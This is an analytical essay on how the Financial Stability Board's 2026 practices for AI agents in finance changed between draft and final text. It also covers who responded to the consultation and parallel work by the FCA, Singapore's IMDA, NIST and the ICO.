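The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July, and published the final text on 15 October. In one of the seven consultation questions, it asked whether the practices struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. In another, it asked for more case studies, especially from firms other than banks. It did not ask specifically how quickly a firm should detect a failure, or what a customer should be able to do about one.

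The removal of the phrase "synthetic employees" attracted more attention than any other change. CNA reported in October that the FSB had dropped a guideline that firms should treat AI as synthetic employees. But the draft guideline seems to have been optional. According to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), it said firms could "consider" adapting their human resources controls to agents.

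Dropping it was still sensible. Some controls on employees do suit agents. The onboarding bank could give its agent a named manager, limit its access to the files its job requires, and cancel that access when the agent is retired. Other controls would mislead the bank. An employee who has handled a hundred applications well during a trial period will probably handle the next one well, but an agent may fail because a document has an unfamiliar layout. A warning from a manager also won't make the agent more careful. And if the bank runs fifty copies of the agent, all fifty may make the same mistake.

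Comparing the two texts shows that much of the advice on oversight was already in the draft.

| Subject | June draft | October final |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with employees | Firms can consider treating agents as "synthetic employees" | Removed; firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |
| Human approval | Needed for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask |
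| Strength of oversight | Depends on the use's importance and risk, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability | The same criteria, with a new statement that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses |
| Risks of not using AI | Firms may be less able to manage risks such as fraud | Firms may become less competitive and less able to detect and manage cyber threats |
| Force | 12 voluntary practices | 12 voluntary practices |

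InfoCom's article *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes the criteria for oversight as part of the final version. The draft's summary already included them in almost the same words, so they can't have come from the consultation. The advice on approval changed more, but it built on an idea the FSB already had. A bank that followed the draft might have set an approval threshold only for payments, while the final text would give it more reason to set triggers for refusal letters and account closures too.

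The revisions were not limited to agents. DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and risks from outside suppliers.

### Who influenced the changes

CNA reports three reasons for the stronger advice on agents: comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Only the first came from the consultation, and CNA does not name any respondents in giving these reasons.

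The timing makes the comments' influence harder to isolate. The public learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day before the FSB's deadline for comments. Most respondents had probably finished writing by then. The FSB had almost three more months to revise its text, and the Medicare break-in also became public during that time. The FSB might have strengthened its advice on agents even if nobody had commented.

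A published response may prove little, and the one from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms, is an example. In a cover letter dated 21 July, GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's efforts towards a consistent international approach and said that agents were expanding the ways its members could use AI. Its *Response to Consultation* asked the FSB to preserve an approach based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral between technologies, and welcomed the draft's recognition that not adopting AI could create risks.

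The final text meets most of these requests. It is voluntary, lets smaller firms do less, and still warns about the risks of not adopting AI. The June draft already had all three features, so GFMA can at most have helped to keep them. However, the FSB moved somewhat away from neutrality between technologies by adding advice specific to agents. It may have judged that a rule written for all AI would miss the risks of software that acts by itself.

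Stephen T, an independent respondent, asked for a tested deactivation function. InfoCom and CNA describe the approval triggers in the final text, but neither mentions such a function. If the FSB left it out, a bank could follow the practices without ever testing whether it can switch off a failing agent. If the FSB briefly explained why it accepted or rejected each major request, the public could see whether it had a good reason.

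### Who takes part

The FSB's (2026) list of respondents has 123 entries. The table groups them by type, though it is hard to tell from their names what some small firms do.

| Type of respondent | Number |
|---|---|
| Industry associations | 31 |
| Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and similar firms | 19 |
| People marked as independent | 17 |
| Public authorities, including one international network of them | 4 |
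| Public-interest groups that work on finance | 2 |
| Others, mostly technology companies and consultancies | 50 |

The financial industry's share of the discussion is larger than these numbers show, because a large bank such as JPMorgan Chase can respond both in its own name and through the associations it belongs to. Some of the technology companies also have a commercial interest, because they sell compliance or risk software that banks might buy to follow the practices.

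The two public-interest groups are Finance Watch, based in Brussels, and Better Markets, based in Washington. The Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, despite its name, represents Indian financial technology companies. No group on the list clearly represents people whom a bank's agent has refused, misled or confused with someone else. Some of the 17 independent respondents may be such people, but the list includes only their names.

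OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are missing from the list too. They may still have contributed, since trade bodies such as techUK may have represented some of them and the FSB let respondents ask not to be published. But the public can't read what the companies behind most of these agents think a bank should be able to monitor.

People affected by agents rarely respond, for practical reasons. They would have had six weeks to read a report of about 60 pages, written for bank directors, and answer questions about its glossary and case studies. Many would not know they had a reason to respond. If the onboarding agent refuses Maria Silva because of another woman's debts, she receives an ordinary letter and may never learn that an agent wrote it.

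Who responds to a consultation can affect what the resulting text covers. Banks know what monitoring costs and how often false alarms interrupt their staff, so they can explain why a proposed control is too burdensome. An applicant refused by mistake knows how long it took to find the error and whether anyone at the bank could correct it. Without the applicant's evidence, a regulator may write detailed advice on approving an agent's actions and say little about correcting its mistakes.

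A regulator could look for this evidence itself by examining complaints about refused accounts, interviewing some of the people who made them, and asking consumer advisers which problems recur. Applicants would not need to know anything about agents, but the regulator would then have to check with the bank whether an agent was involved.

The list includes Singapore's IMDA, which had revised its own framework for agents three weeks before the FSB published its draft. Such exchanges can spread good ideas quickly, but they may also spread omissions if each body hears mainly from other authorities and large companies.

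### Singapore's revision after release

IMDA released its framework in January as guidance that companies could use immediately, then revised it in May after they commented. By contrast, a bank that wanted settled advice from the FSB had to wait until October.

The two main additions, on automation bias and multi-agent systems, concern problems that companies may notice only after they start using agents. Both additions give deployers more to do, so industry feedback doesn't always weaken a text. But IMDA set no deadline for detecting failures and no threshold for alerts, the two changes that would have limited deployers' discretion most.

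Organisations that gave feedback were also more likely to influence the text if they already had agents to describe. Their experience is useful, but a company that decided an agent was too dangerous to deploy may have learned just as much and is less likely to submit a success story.

### What UK firms asked for

In the UK, it is easier to trace a result back to a request. The House of Commons Treasury Committee made recommendations to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) after an inquiry into AI in finance, and in March 2026 the FCA responded by promising examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA then ran an online survey asking firms what worked, what was difficult and which topics the examples should cover. The FCA published the guidance in October with 20 short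 case studies.

Meanwhile, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, was leading a review of how AI might change retail finance by 2030. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes its finding that respondents "did not seek changes to this system". They wanted to know how existing rules applied to AI. The FCA explained this in the October guidance and in its November page on agents, without writing a new rulebook for AI.

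This is the clearest case of a regulator doing what respondents asked, though the FCA already favoured what they asked for. Regulated firms, unsurprisingly, preferred clearer guidance to new duties. But the FCA also consulted consumer bodies, academics and technology providers, so it heard from a wider range of people than its survey of firms suggests.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms added governance only after deploying AI, or did not adapt their monitoring when a system changed. A survey asking firms to describe their own difficulties might have missed this, but the FCA could also check what firms said against evidence from its supervision and its tests with them.

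The same article reports that four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing, but only 40% of consumers realised they would have no recourse after acting on advice from a general-purpose AI model. People who don't know that a protection is missing are unlikely to ask for it in a consultation.

### Consultations that are harder to judge

NIST's request for information on agent security, which closed in March, reportedly received 932 comments, more than seven times as many as the FSB received. The number is weak evidence of the comments' influence, and there is no draft to compare with a later text because NIST asked its questions before drafting any rules.

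NIST's October design tenets widened the scope of its February paper on agent identity to include consumer uses. Readers of the February paper may have pushed for this, since it included a list of questions for them. But consumer agents also spread during those eight months, so NIST might have widened the scope anyway.

In Congress, Senator Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July. Outsiders had 22 days to persuade his staff to change the draft. A senator has no duty to publish such comments or explain which ones he accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine found two gaps in the pending bill, one on browser agents and one on how to divide losses. Both matter to consumers, and the committee could still fill them.

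The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, made enquiries about agents in October 2026. It has also set a six-week call for evidence for a statutory code on agentic AI. Respondents can influence the code before officials settle on a draft. The code could carry more weight than the FSB's practices, because UK courts must take a statutory data protection code into account where it is relevant to a case.

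A data protection code could address the conflict between keeping a full trace and limiting the personal data in it. Businesses will be able to describe the cost of storing and protecting logs. The Information Commissioner also receives complaints from individuals, which could show what happens when someone asks for records of an agent's mistake and the business has none.

### Is it still early?

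Adoption figures depend on how adoption is defined. The Paypers cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which 86% of financial firms used AI, but that includes older techniques such as statistical fraud detection. Khaleej Times reports that in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of respondents said they used agents, including 23% who had gone beyond pilots by expanding their use of agents or reorganising work around them.

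The 23% is probably the better guide to how hard change has become. A bank testing an agent with ten employees can still replace it if its records are poor, but a bank that has redesigned its onboarding around the agent would have to retrain staff, move data and perhaps accept slower service during the switch.

Consumer finance firms may be adopting AI agents faster than regulators are writing rules for them. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that at least ten brokers and software suppliers connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, when no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. The trading platform eToro began letting investors delegate trades to their own agents in March. Existing duties still applied, such as the US market access rule for brokers. But a capital limit protects the broker and the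 market, and may not help a customer whose agent buys a modest amount of the wrong share.

Agents are also doing more consequential work. Srikumar and Nguyen's figures cover only the 16 months to February 2026, during which tools for direct action rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. The figures don't show how many organisations use agents, or how many of the actions are risky, since editing a file and making a payment both count as direct action. But they suggest that a norm written for agents that mostly read and search would already have been out of date when the FSB began its consultation.

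In the foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Mills writes that developers released more than 20 frontier models after he started work in late 2025, and that the ground had "shifted as we worked". He still warns against rushing to write rules, and wants preparation for safe adoption to move faster. This is reasonable if the preparation includes records and stop functions, which become harder to add later, but less convincing if it means waiting for the technology to stabilize before asking anyone to monitor it.

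According to The Paypers, the FCA has since decided to carry out six of the review's seven recommendations through its existing work, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on further consultation. The FCA also says it will keep updating its guidance. This approach resembles Collingridge's advice to act in ways that are easy to correct, and tests can reveal failures that no respondent predicted. But it could reduce the public's role, because a consumer group can respond to a published draft more easily than it can observe a test inside a bank.

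There is still time to influence some norms. OpenTelemetry had not officially released its format for agent traces by late August, and NIST has yet to publish its practice guide on agent identity. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and the leading AI developers on a framework for agents in finance that will cover their identity, delegated authority and accountability. Including consumer groups from the start would let them ask for a clear record of what each customer authorised, before banks and developers build systems without one.
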